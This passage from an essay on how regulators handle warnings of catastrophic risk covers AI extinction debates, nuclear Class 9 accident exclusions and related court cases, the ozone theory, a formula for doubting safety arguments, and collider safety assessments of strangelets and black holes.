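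Boisjoly's warning was unusually good. He knew the part, he named the condition under which it would fail, and that condition was forecast for the next morning. A regulator who heeded every warning of that quality would have few to deal with. Most warnings about new technologies are vaguer and come from people who did not build the technology.

### *Nature* and the warnings about AI

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called talk of extinction fearmongering and suggested that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The following week, the *Washington Post* ran a piece that called the danger "purely hypothetical".

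Price accuses *Nature* of something close to recklessness for treating a contested question as closed. The people its editors dismissed included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, and Price argues that the editors cannot have gathered enough expertise on the other side to be as certain as the stakes required. He accepts that there are major figures on both sides and does not say that Russell is right.

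The editors could answer that they were writing about where attention should go, not estimating a probability. Attention is scarce, and people were already suffering from the harms the editors had in mind. Price replies that the same institutions will have to govern both kinds of risk, so it makes little sense to study one and ignore the other. He seems to be right, though that leaves open how to divide a fixed budget. The point about the companies' motives may well be true, but it has little bearing on whether the technology is dangerous. As for the probability, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent, far above any threshold that Price's rule could set.

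### The cost to scientists of sounding odd

A regulator can act only on warnings that somebody is willing to give. Price (2022) argues in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that scientists have a professional reason to keep quiet about strange dangers. In 2012, when he and two others were planning a Cambridge centre to study extinction risks, he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of its subjects had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They hoped the university's good name would make the subjects professionally safer for others to work on.

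Price describes a "reputation trap", in which respectable scientists avoid a disreputable topic, and the few who look at it with an open mind become disreputable too. The evidence then goes unread, however good it is. He recalls that colleagues scoffed when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren claimed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The two later won a Nobel prize for the discovery. The delay meant some years of bad treatment for ulcer patients. If the warning were about a new route to a pandemic, a similar delay could kill millions of people.

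Price's longest example, cold fusion, weakens his case. Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear reactions can produce useful energy at close to room temperature. In 2015 Price thought that an Italian engineer, Andrea Rossi, seemed to be going "from strength to strength" with a reactor of this kind, and he had bet a physicist friend a dinner on it. Rossi ended up in a lawsuit with his American backer, and in 2019 researchers funded by Google to look for cold fusion reported that they had found no evidence of it. The physicists who had refused to look had saved some time. Price could fairly reply that they should still have looked before dismissing the claim, because the cost of looking was small compared with the value of a new source of energy. He also concedes that far more fringe ideas have come to nothing than have later won acceptance.

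### Class 9 accidents

Price's examples are about managers, editors and scientists. The best-documented case of a regulator setting aside a severe danger as too unlikely to discuss is American nuclear power in the 1970s. The accidents were smaller than the catastrophes this subject is mainly about. An official study in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident would kill up to 3,400 people. But the paperwork shows in detail how officials can stop considering a danger.

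The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to publish a statement of the likely environmental effects before they approve a major project, but it does not forbid harmful projects. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed rules for what these statements should say about accidents. It sorted accidents into nine classes. Class 1 covered trivial mishaps, Class 8 covered accidents that a plant's safety systems had to be able to handle, and Class 9 covered anything worse, where one safeguard after another failed.

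The Commission admitted that the consequences of a Class 9 accident "could be severe". But it held that the probability was so small that the environmental risk was extremely low, and that applicants therefore need not discuss such accidents. Denton's *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, a staff paper drafted at the successor agency after the policy had failed, lists the objections from the comment period. One was that the Commission had offered no analysis showing that Class 9 accidents were so improbable. The agency never replied. It also never adopted the rules, which remained a proposal for more than eight years, though its staff followed them anyway.

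By Denton's account, the section on accidents in each environmental statement took about one working day to write. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, described the usual result in *Item A-33* of its list of unresolved issues as two pages of narrative and a one-page table that left out Class 9 accidents. Engineers considered severe accidents to some extent when they chose sites and designed plants. But the environmental statement was typically the only licensing document that the public and other agencies read widely, so the exclusion mainly removed public discussion of these accidents.

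The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of the Interior both objected, and wanted numerical estimates for Class 9 accidents. From 1973 the nuclear staff answered by pointing to a large study of reactor safety still in progress, and the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to wait for it.

A local group in North Carolina challenged the licence for two reactors 17 miles from Charlotte. It lost in *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies. The judges held that a probability can be so low as to make an event "almost totally unworthy of consideration". They turned to the 1957 study for evidence that the probability was that low here. Some of the experts it consulted had refused to give a number because they thought it would be meaningless. The others' estimates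 had ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year, a 10,000-fold spread. The judges were impressed that everyone agreed the chance was exceedingly low.

The court acknowledged that risk depends on both probability and damage, and the local group had made its task harder by concentrating on the damage and leaving the probability unchallenged. But the judges had accepted a figure that nobody had tested, and later courts relied on their decision. The final reactor safety study, published in October 1975, found Class 9 accidents significantly more likely than the experts of 1957 had thought. In September 1978 a review group reported that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, only that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. That December, the judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Hodder v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978)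 mentioned the higher estimate but set it aside, calling it "well settled" that the agency could ignore Class 9 accidents because of their "extreme improbability".

Three months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. The accident refuted the idea that a chain of failures worse than the design allowed for was too improbable to discuss. But the containment building held and little radiation escaped, so this was not the disaster that the 1957 study had described, and it didn't refute an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with mass casualties.

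Denton's paper set out four options for the agency. It could change nothing, which would spare an overstretched staff but invite more criticism. It could move accidents like Three Mile Island into Class 8 and keep a smaller Class 9 that still needed no discussion, which would preserve "a semblance of continuity with past practice". It could drop the classes and estimate the risks at each plant. Or it could do one general study of accidents for all plants, which would take years.

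The staff recommended dropping the classes, and the agency did so in June 1980. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Accident Considerations Under the National Environmental Policy Act* withdrew the 1971 proposal and required future environmental statements to cover accidents that melt the core, giving roughly equal attention to their probability and their consequences. The Commission's first reason was that the proposal had ruled out discussing the accidents that the reactor safety study had found made up most of the risk. But the change applied mainly to new reviews, and the Commission said it was not, on its own, a reason to reopen old ones.

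Institutions in other countries also treated severe failures as practically impossible. After the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, reporters found that the plant's own report on accident management had called a severe accident "practically unthinkable" from an engineering standpoint. White (2011), in *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"*, notes that when a safety device failed on BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig a year earlier, a BP spokesman said that type of failure had "seemed inconceivable".

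### "Remote and speculative" harms

American environmental law lets agencies leave some dangers out of their reviews, as it must, because anyone can invent an unlimited number of them. The usual test is whether a harm is "remote and speculative", but courts have not always agreed on what that means.

In 1983 people living near Three Mile Island argued before the Supreme Court that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm their mental health. The Court ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study this harm. The justices reasoned that the risk of an accident is not itself an effect on the environment, because a risk is by definition "unrealized in the physical world". For the purposes of the statute, they took the side that exposure to a risk is not already a harm, which philosophers dispute. They added that the effects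 of an accident itself would be an entirely different case.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, opponents of a storage site for used nuclear fuel in California asked the NRC to consider terrorism. The agency refused, and in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* it argued that an attack was so remote and speculative that it need not examine the consequences. The appeals court for the western states rejected this argument in 2006, adding that the agency could not leave out a danger just because it could not put a number on it. Three years later, another appeals court sided with the agency in a case from New Jersey, reasoning that too many events would have to occur between the granting of a licence and a successful attack. White prefers the second ruling and argues that the western court left out several steps, such as whether terrorists would choose that target and succeed.

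The D.C. Circuit stated the test most clearly in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The NRC had decided that power stations could safely keep used fuel in pools of water for 60 years after their licences ended, twice as long as before. Because it had found a pool fire very unlikely, it had not examined what a fire would do. The judges sent the decision back. They held that an agency may skip the consequences only if a harm is so remote and speculative that its probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must "put the weights on both sides of the scale". They cited the 1975 Carolina decision, which the agency had relied on for the opposite conclusion.

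The judges also objected to the agency's argument that future leaks from the pools would do negligible harm because past leaks had. They replied that past leaks might have been harmless because of where they happened, or by "sheer luck". The agency had made the mistake of judging a gamble by its result, and it was encouraging to see a court catch it.

The 2012 test comes close to Price's rule, because a low probability is no longer enough to end the discussion. Its weakness is that someone at the agency has to decide whether a probability is effectively zero before anyone has worked out how bad the harm would be. Under Price's rule, how low the probability must be depends on how much is at stake. A 1 in 10 million chance is effectively zero for most purposes, but not when the harm is human extinction.

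In April the NRC (2026) changed the rules again, issuing a regulation that settles many environmental questions for all new reactors together. According to *NRC Finalizes Generic Environmental Impact Statement for New Nuclear Reactors* (2026), the agency added severe accidents to that group late in the process, for plants and sites that stay within stated limits. Patel (2026) reports in *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* that in July a federal appeals court upheld a similar general review of severe accidents for older plants seeking to renew their licences.

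This differs from 1971, when there was no analysis at all. Analysing a danger once for many plants is sensible if the plants are similar. Denton's paper pointed out in 1980 that a general study amounts to a judgement that the differences between plants and sites are minor. That judgement is easier to defend for reactors that have run for 40 years than for designs that nobody has built.

A further proposal, from July 2026, comes closer to the old exclusion. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that advises on such rules, the NRC would no longer review effects that are remote in time or place, or that result from a long chain of causes. Severe accidents tend to result from such chains. In comments posted by the California Attorney General, several state attorneys general have urged the agency to withdraw the proposal and keep covering every reasonably foreseeable impact.

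### The ozone layer and "a science fiction tale"

People who say that the authorities laughed at a real danger most often quote a phrase from the ozone case. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. Chlorofluorocarbons were so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

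In 1975 the chairman of DuPont, the largest manufacturer, is supposed to have called the theory "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense". Modern versions of the quotation usually go back to a 1997 Greenpeace paper about DuPont, which cites the trade magazine *Chemical Week* for 16 July 1975. The magazine is a better authority than a campaign paper, but it is still second-hand, and the three fragments come without the sentences around them, so it is safest to treat the remark as unconfirmed. DuPont's official position was milder. In newspaper advertisements that summer, the company promised to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard.

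American regulators, unlike the chairman, took the theory seriously. A federal task force reported in June 1975 that there was legitimate cause for concern. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, though it advised waiting up to two years before restricting the gases. Federal agencies banned the gases from most spray cans in March 1978, less than four years after the original paper and before anyone had measured a loss of ozone that they could confidently attribute to them.

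The next steps were less impressive. The European Community settled for a freeze on production capacity and a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. In the United States, a plan to limit the remaining uses stalled in the early 1980s. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that eventually phased the gases out. So there was a real delay, but it came after officials had accepted the danger and dealt with spray cans, which were the easiest part of the problem because they had cheap substitutes that refrigerators still lacked.

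### What policymakers say in interviews

Most evidence about official attitudes comes from documents and public remarks, in which people are careful. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who dealt with AI or biotechnology and gave them pseudonyms. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked in companies and campaign groups. The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes, with open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments were handling them.

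The researchers sorted the answers into four themes. The first was scepticism, by which they meant that interviewees doubted whether governments could cope, not whether the dangers were real. One UN health specialist said in early 2020 that if a crisis hit tomorrow, it would be "too late". A government adviser predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemics seriously only after one had happened.

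The second theme was realism about politics. Officials answer to voters, work within budgets and compete with other agencies, and they are rarely rewarded for preventing an event that may never come. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who only have time to think about the next thing. The third theme was the influence an individual official could still have, often by choosing the right words. One official had helped a congressional staffer make a small change to the wording of a directive, which led to a significant amount of money going to research. The fourth was a hope that scientists, funders and companies might manage some of these risks where governments did not.

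Wording mattered because the subject was embarrassing. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders and struck them as "too far out", and suggested the phrase "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another had experienced what Price calls the reputation trap. This person, who had left government for a campaign group, hoped that in three to five years they could mention existential risk to a four-star general without being looked at "like I'm a doomsday prepper".

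Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that their sixteen interviewees cannot represent all policymakers. They found them through trusted contacts and then through those people's contacts, which probably favoured people who already cared about the subject. Still, none of the interviewees they quote calls the dangers science fiction. Nathan and Hyams conclude that catastrophic risks are often neglected almost by accident, because overworked people deal with the most immediate problems. They compare this with climate change, where most senior officials accepted the science long ago and still failed to act decisively.

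### Whether regulators call such risks science fiction

The Atomic Energy Commission is the clearest example of a regulator that set a danger aside, and it did so on the grounds that the danger was too improbable. The claim that regulators have tended to dismiss catastrophic risks as science fiction does not fit these cases well. The difference matters because somebody can check whether a danger is improbable, but no evidence about likelihood can answer the charge that it is science fiction, which places it among the subjects that serious people don't discuss. For years nobody at the Commission checked, which was a serious failure, but the objectors had a definite claim to attack, and they eventually won.

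In the other cases, the harshest words came from elsewhere. A manufacturer reportedly mocked the ozone theory. NASA, which was appalled by the engineers' warning, ran the shuttle and was not an outside regulator. And when *Nature* told people in 2023 to stop talking about AI doomsday, politicians were starting to talk about it. Price mentions discussions that year in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

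Officials have played down the danger from AI for different reasons. A 2016 White House report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected that a Californian safety bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks". The following year the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The 2016 report judged the danger too distant to affect policy yet, Lofgren wanted to put other harms first, and Vance thought caution would mean giving up too much. A regulator could hold any of these views without believing the danger was imaginary.

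Governments have not dropped the subject either. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers for the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which treats losing control of AI as a risk on which experts disagree. The historical record supports a narrower complaint than the usual one: regulators tend to declare a danger too unlikely or too distant to examine, and then leave that judgement unchecked.

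### Warnings that came to nothing

Even the narrower complaint rests on a selected list of cases. People remember Boisjoly because the *Challenger* broke apart. Engineers have presumably also opposed many launches that went ahead safely, but nobody teaches those cases to students. A list of ignored warnings that proved correct will always make ignoring warnings look foolish. To know how much attention a typical warning deserves, you would also need to count the warnings that proved unfounded.

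Some well-known warnings of catastrophe proved false, including Teller's concern that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and fears that particle colliders would destroy the Earth. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu killed a soldier at an army base in New Jersey, American officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918 and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal.

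Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases for the European Environment Agency in 2013, all of which critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They judged that only four, including swine flu and the sweetener saccharin, were clear instances of regulators acting against a danger that turned out not to exist. In many of the rest, the danger was real or the evidence was still unsettled, and in others regulators had never acted on the alarm. This is useful evidence against the idea that regulators often act on false alarms. But it doesn't give the odds that a warning is right, because false alarms that everyone ignored, probably the most common kind, aren't counted as regulatory mistakes. The count also came from an agency that favours precaution, and deciding which cases remain unsettled takes a good deal of judgement.

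Experimental evidence also suggests that people overreact to frightening possibilities. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $10 if the shock was 99 per cent likely and $7 if it was only 1 per cent likely. When the threat was losing $20, the answers at the same probabilities were $18 and $1, which is much closer to what the probabilities warrant. The questions were hypothetical and the groups of students were small, so the exact amounts don't mean much. But the result suggests that once an outcome is vivid enough, people largely ignore how likely it is.

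Disagreement among experts can make this worse. The economist Kip Viscusi found in 1997 that people who received conflicting estimates of an environmental risk gave too much weight to the more alarming one. Risk estimates for most new technologies differ widely, so someone who always believes the higher figure will be frightened of nearly all of them.

Governments can also overreact to a small chance of catastrophe. White recalls the doctrine attributed to Dick Cheney, the American vice-president at the time of the 2001 attacks, that even a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack called for the same response as a certainty. Under Price's rule, a 1 per cent chance of something terrible deserves urgent investigation, but it shouldn't be treated as a certainty, because the response can do terrible harm too. In 2003 the Bush administration, in which Cheney served, invaded Iraq to remove weapons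 that turned out not to exist.

So officials have good reason to fear both overreacting and missing a real danger. These fears conflict less when the regulator is deciding what to investigate than they do later, because losing a few weeks of a soil chemist's time to a false alarm is much less serious than an invasion. The regulator could also begin to fill in the missing count by recording every warning it receives about the microbe and why it pursued or dropped each one. In 20 years, somebody could then check how often letters like the botanist's had been right.

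## Estimating a small probability when the safety argument may be wrong

The microbe's safety report gives the chance of extinction as 1 in a million. The scientists calculated this figure assuming their reasoning was sound, as anyone making such a calculation must. The regulator can doubt that reasoning, and even a little doubt can greatly change a probability this small.

### The formula

Call the catastrophe X, and let A be the claim that the safety argument is sound. The scientists have estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The regulator needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether the argument is sound or not. These two cases cover everything and cannot overlap, so their probabilities add:

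P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens equals the chance that the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Treating the unsound case in the same way gives the formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied to catastrophic risks:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

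In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so they allow only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. If it is flawed, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a billion to the overall probability, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would be almost pointless.

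For the microbe, suppose the regulator sees a 1 in 100 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

or about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the scientists' figure. Expected deaths rise from 8,000 to about 88,000. That is still far below the 10 million lives the microbe would save, so a regulator who goes by expected value and counts only people alive today would approve it as before. To reverse that verdict, the chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be about one in eight. But a regulator who refused to accept any risk above 1 in 100,000 would have approved the microbe on the scientists' figure and would now turn it down.

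The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low. Adding 1 in 100,000 to a 10 per cent risk gives 10.001 per cent, a negligible change. The correction matters most when an expert calls something impossible, as Bethe did with igniting the atmosphere. That sets P(X|A) to zero but does not settle how likely X is if the expert is mistaken.

### How often careful people make mistakes

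To use the formula, somebody has to put a number on P(not A). Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model covers the positions, speeds and masses of the particular bodies, and the decision about which other planets to leave out. The calculation is the arithmetic. The theory and the model don't have to be perfectly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. If T and M mean that they are, and C means that the calculation is correct, then

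P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

C stands on its own because people can do the sums correctly whether or not their assumptions are any good.

All three kinds of failure have happened to capable people. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The lithium-7 error in the Castle Bravo test was a failure of the model, since the designers understood the underlying physics. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. Kelvin had also assumed that heat could not circulate inside the planet, which was a fault in the model, so the categories can be hard to separate.

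Ord and colleagues use evidence from medicine to estimate how often such mistakes occur. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, but one statistical analysis suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues guess that analysts make 1 mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

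None of these figures measures how often safety arguments fail. Some retractions are for misconduct, and most rounding errors leave a paper's conclusion intact. But journals retract only papers whose faults somebody has noticed. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2017) uses the figures to suggest that the chance of an error in a particle collider's safety assessment is about 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The 1 in 10 estimate seems too pessimistic, since it is based on errors in individual statistics.

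Johnson also gives an example much closer to the subject. In 2007 a magnet for a new collider burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a "very simple balance of forces", in the words of the director of the laboratory that built it. Four engineering reviews had missed the mistake.

### Why doubt raises the estimate

Doubt about the argument behind an estimate of 1 in a billion should raise the estimate, because it has almost no room to fall and practically any other value will be higher. Ord and colleagues accept as a general point that a mistake could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than reported, and say that doubt should lower an estimate that is extremely high.

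This reply doesn't settle how much higher the probability should be. P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, is roughly what a sensible person would estimate if the safety report had never existed. For most activities, that is close to zero. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but nobody knows of any way it could, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. A microbe designed to spread through the world's soil is different, because people can describe ways it might cause a famine.

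Another objection is that the doubt can never go away, because any new argument might be flawed too. Ord and colleagues reply that the doubt can shrink. If two arguments each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The remaining doubt only has to be small enough for what is at stake.

They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, a reported risk of 1 in a billion becomes about 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times higher.

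### Brookhaven and the strangelets

This reasoning has been tested more thoroughly on particle colliders than on any other technology. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader who asked whether a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a black hole by smashing gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might conceivably produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a third type of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it turned the Earth into a dense ball about the size of a sports stadium. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but newspapers immediately reported the possibility.

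Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that four unlikely things would all have to be true for a disaster to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage, a collision would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. They also noted that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been striking the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

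Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the argument from the Moon. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. The beams in Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, would meet head-on and might leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and his colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see few supernovae, so such strangelets must be rare, and from this they calculated a risk of at most 2 in a billion per year of running. They concluded that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

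The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this doesn't follow. If the yearly risk were as high as their limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years would be 63 per cent. The Brookhaven panel had made a similar mistake in the first version of its report, which described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent's figure of 120 expected deaths comes from Dar and colleagues' main limit. The same multiplication gives much higher figures for most of the other published limits.

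| Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|
| Dar and colleagues, main limit: 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, if the Earth's destruction were slow: 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, weakest limit in the first version: 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, weakest limit after revision: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, strongest limit after revision: 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

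As Kent stresses, these are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on an upper bound alone must be willing to accept a risk that high. Multiplying the bound by the world's population is the ordinary way to compare a small chance of many deaths with a larger chance of a few, though De Rújula told *New Scientist* that doing so was "absurd". Kent reads British rules on nuclear waste as forbidding a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people. An equally strict limit on the risk of killing everyone would be about 1 in a million billion per year.

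After Kent complained, the panel withdrew the reassuring phrases and said it would not judge what level of risk was acceptable. According to Kent, the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in 2003.

The panel argued in its defence that it had never needed the limits, because the physics ruled out a disaster. It noted that no limit is possible for someone willing to assume any physics at all. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) lists several ways the limits could fail, but agrees that these do not affect the theoretical arguments. The panel's defence is reasonable, but it makes the case for safety depend on how far people should trust the theory.

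Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to limit. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that the safety case had not allowed for selection bias, which arises because only survivors can observe the historical record. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. None of the flaws found so far in the Brookhaven arguments has concealed a real danger.

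### Black holes at CERN

The Brookhaven panel was most confident in ruling out the danger from black holes. They calculated how close a collision would come to making one, on a scale where 1 means a black hole forms. Even on generous assumptions, the result was 10^-22, and they thought it "pointless to attempt refinements". They wrote that a collider anywhere near powerful enough would be "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

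The Brookhaven panel had assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that if space has extra, hidden dimensions, gravity could be far stronger at very short distances than anyone had supposed. In that case, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at CERN near Geneva, might make a black hole every second. The Brookhaven machine was too weak to do this even on the new theory, so the panel was right about that machine. But its forecast for later colliders held up for only two years. The enormous margin gave no protection because the weak point was the theory, which more careful arithmetic would not have exposed.

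CERN appointed a new panel, whose members accepted in 2003 that black holes "will be produced" if the new theory was right. They relied instead on Stephen Hawking's 1974 prediction that black holes lose mass by giving off radiation, and that smaller ones shrink faster. One made at the LHC should be gone in about 10^-27 seconds. Nobody had observed this effect, but few physicists doubted it.

The following year, William Unruh, who had helped to establish Hawking's result, cast doubt on it. In *On the Universality of the Hawking Effect*, he and Schützhold set out three general conditions under which black holes would radiate as Hawking said. They also found cases in which black holes would not, and concluded that whether real ones do "remains an open question". When opponents of the LHC cited the paper, Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed the point, because for black holes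 not to evaporate, physics "would really, really have to be weird". That suggests a very small chance of a flaw, but CERN's case now rested on an effect that a leading theorist of the effect had publicly called unproven.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore assumes that black holes do *not* evaporate and examines what would follow. The Earth has survived cosmic-ray collisions more energetic than any in the LHC, but this doesn't show that such black holes would be harmless, for the same reason that the argument about the Moon doesn't. Black holes made by cosmic rays would move so fast that they would pass straight through the planet, whereas a few of those made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

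How quickly a trapped black hole would grow depends on the number of extra dimensions. With three or more, it would need at least 6 billion years to threaten the Earth, by which time the Sun will probably have destroyed the planet. With one or two, it might need only tens or hundreds of thousands of years. To rule out this danger, Giddings and Mangano needed objects dense enough to stop even the fast black holes that cosmic rays would create. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields slow down the cosmic rays. White dwarfs, the compact remains of burnt-out stars, worked better. In the dangerous cases, black holes would have destroyed these stars within a few thousand years, yet astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Eight of them had the right mass, magnetic field and age.

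The extra dimensions affect gravity only below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, the white dwarfs should not have survived. These ranges overlap, so the two parts of the argument together cover every possible distance.

### The physics since 2008

Nobody has seen a black hole evaporate, and theorists still argue about the details. According to one recent proposal, the information stored in a black hole drastically slows its evaporation by the time it has lost half its mass. *The Forgetful Black Hole* (2026) gives a theoretical counterexample. The slowdown would matter most for larger black holes, and *Can a Breakdown of Hawking Evaporation Open a New Mass Window* (2025) describes how it could have preserved those of 10 kilograms or more since the early universe.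 But the strength of the slowdown depends on the black hole's entropy, which is tiny for any black hole a collider could make. By the same formula, it might lengthen a lifetime of 10^-27 seconds by a factor of a few hundred, which would make no difference to safety.

The argument from white dwarfs has held up, though a related calculation needed correcting. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, studied a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. They noticed that Giddings and Mangano had simplified their model by giving every black hole the lowest possible mass, and had therefore undercounted those that the Earth would trap. For the proposed collider, the same simplification would have missed between 30 and 50 per cent of them. Experts had overlooked this error for years, but it does not affect the evidence from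 the stars.

The LHC has found no sign of black holes either. *Search for quantum black holes in lepton+jet final states* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) reports none in collisions recorded from 2022 to 2024. This excludes several models up to a mass scale of 9.4 trillion electronvolts, the strongest limit so far. The result makes the theory behind the scare less likely, though the search looked for black holes that fall apart at once, not stable ones. The Earth's survival since the LHC started up is much weaker evidence, because a black hole that needed 100,000 years to grow would have had no noticeable effect yet.

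### Experts with a stake in the answer

Almost everyone qualified to check the LHC's safety had some connection with the experiment. Johnson, whose main concern is how courts should review such risks, cites CERN's statement that half the world's particle physicists come there to do research, and adds that most of the others are their friends and acquaintances. CERN's official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors, at least four of them from CERN. One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, helped to assess an argument he had co-written with Steven Giddings, who already had approval for a visiting post at CERN.

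The CERN physicists who defended Brookhaven also had interests at stake. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, another legal study, observes that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, which ought to make their defence more credible. But *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier history of the dispute, points out that CERN was planning similar experiments.

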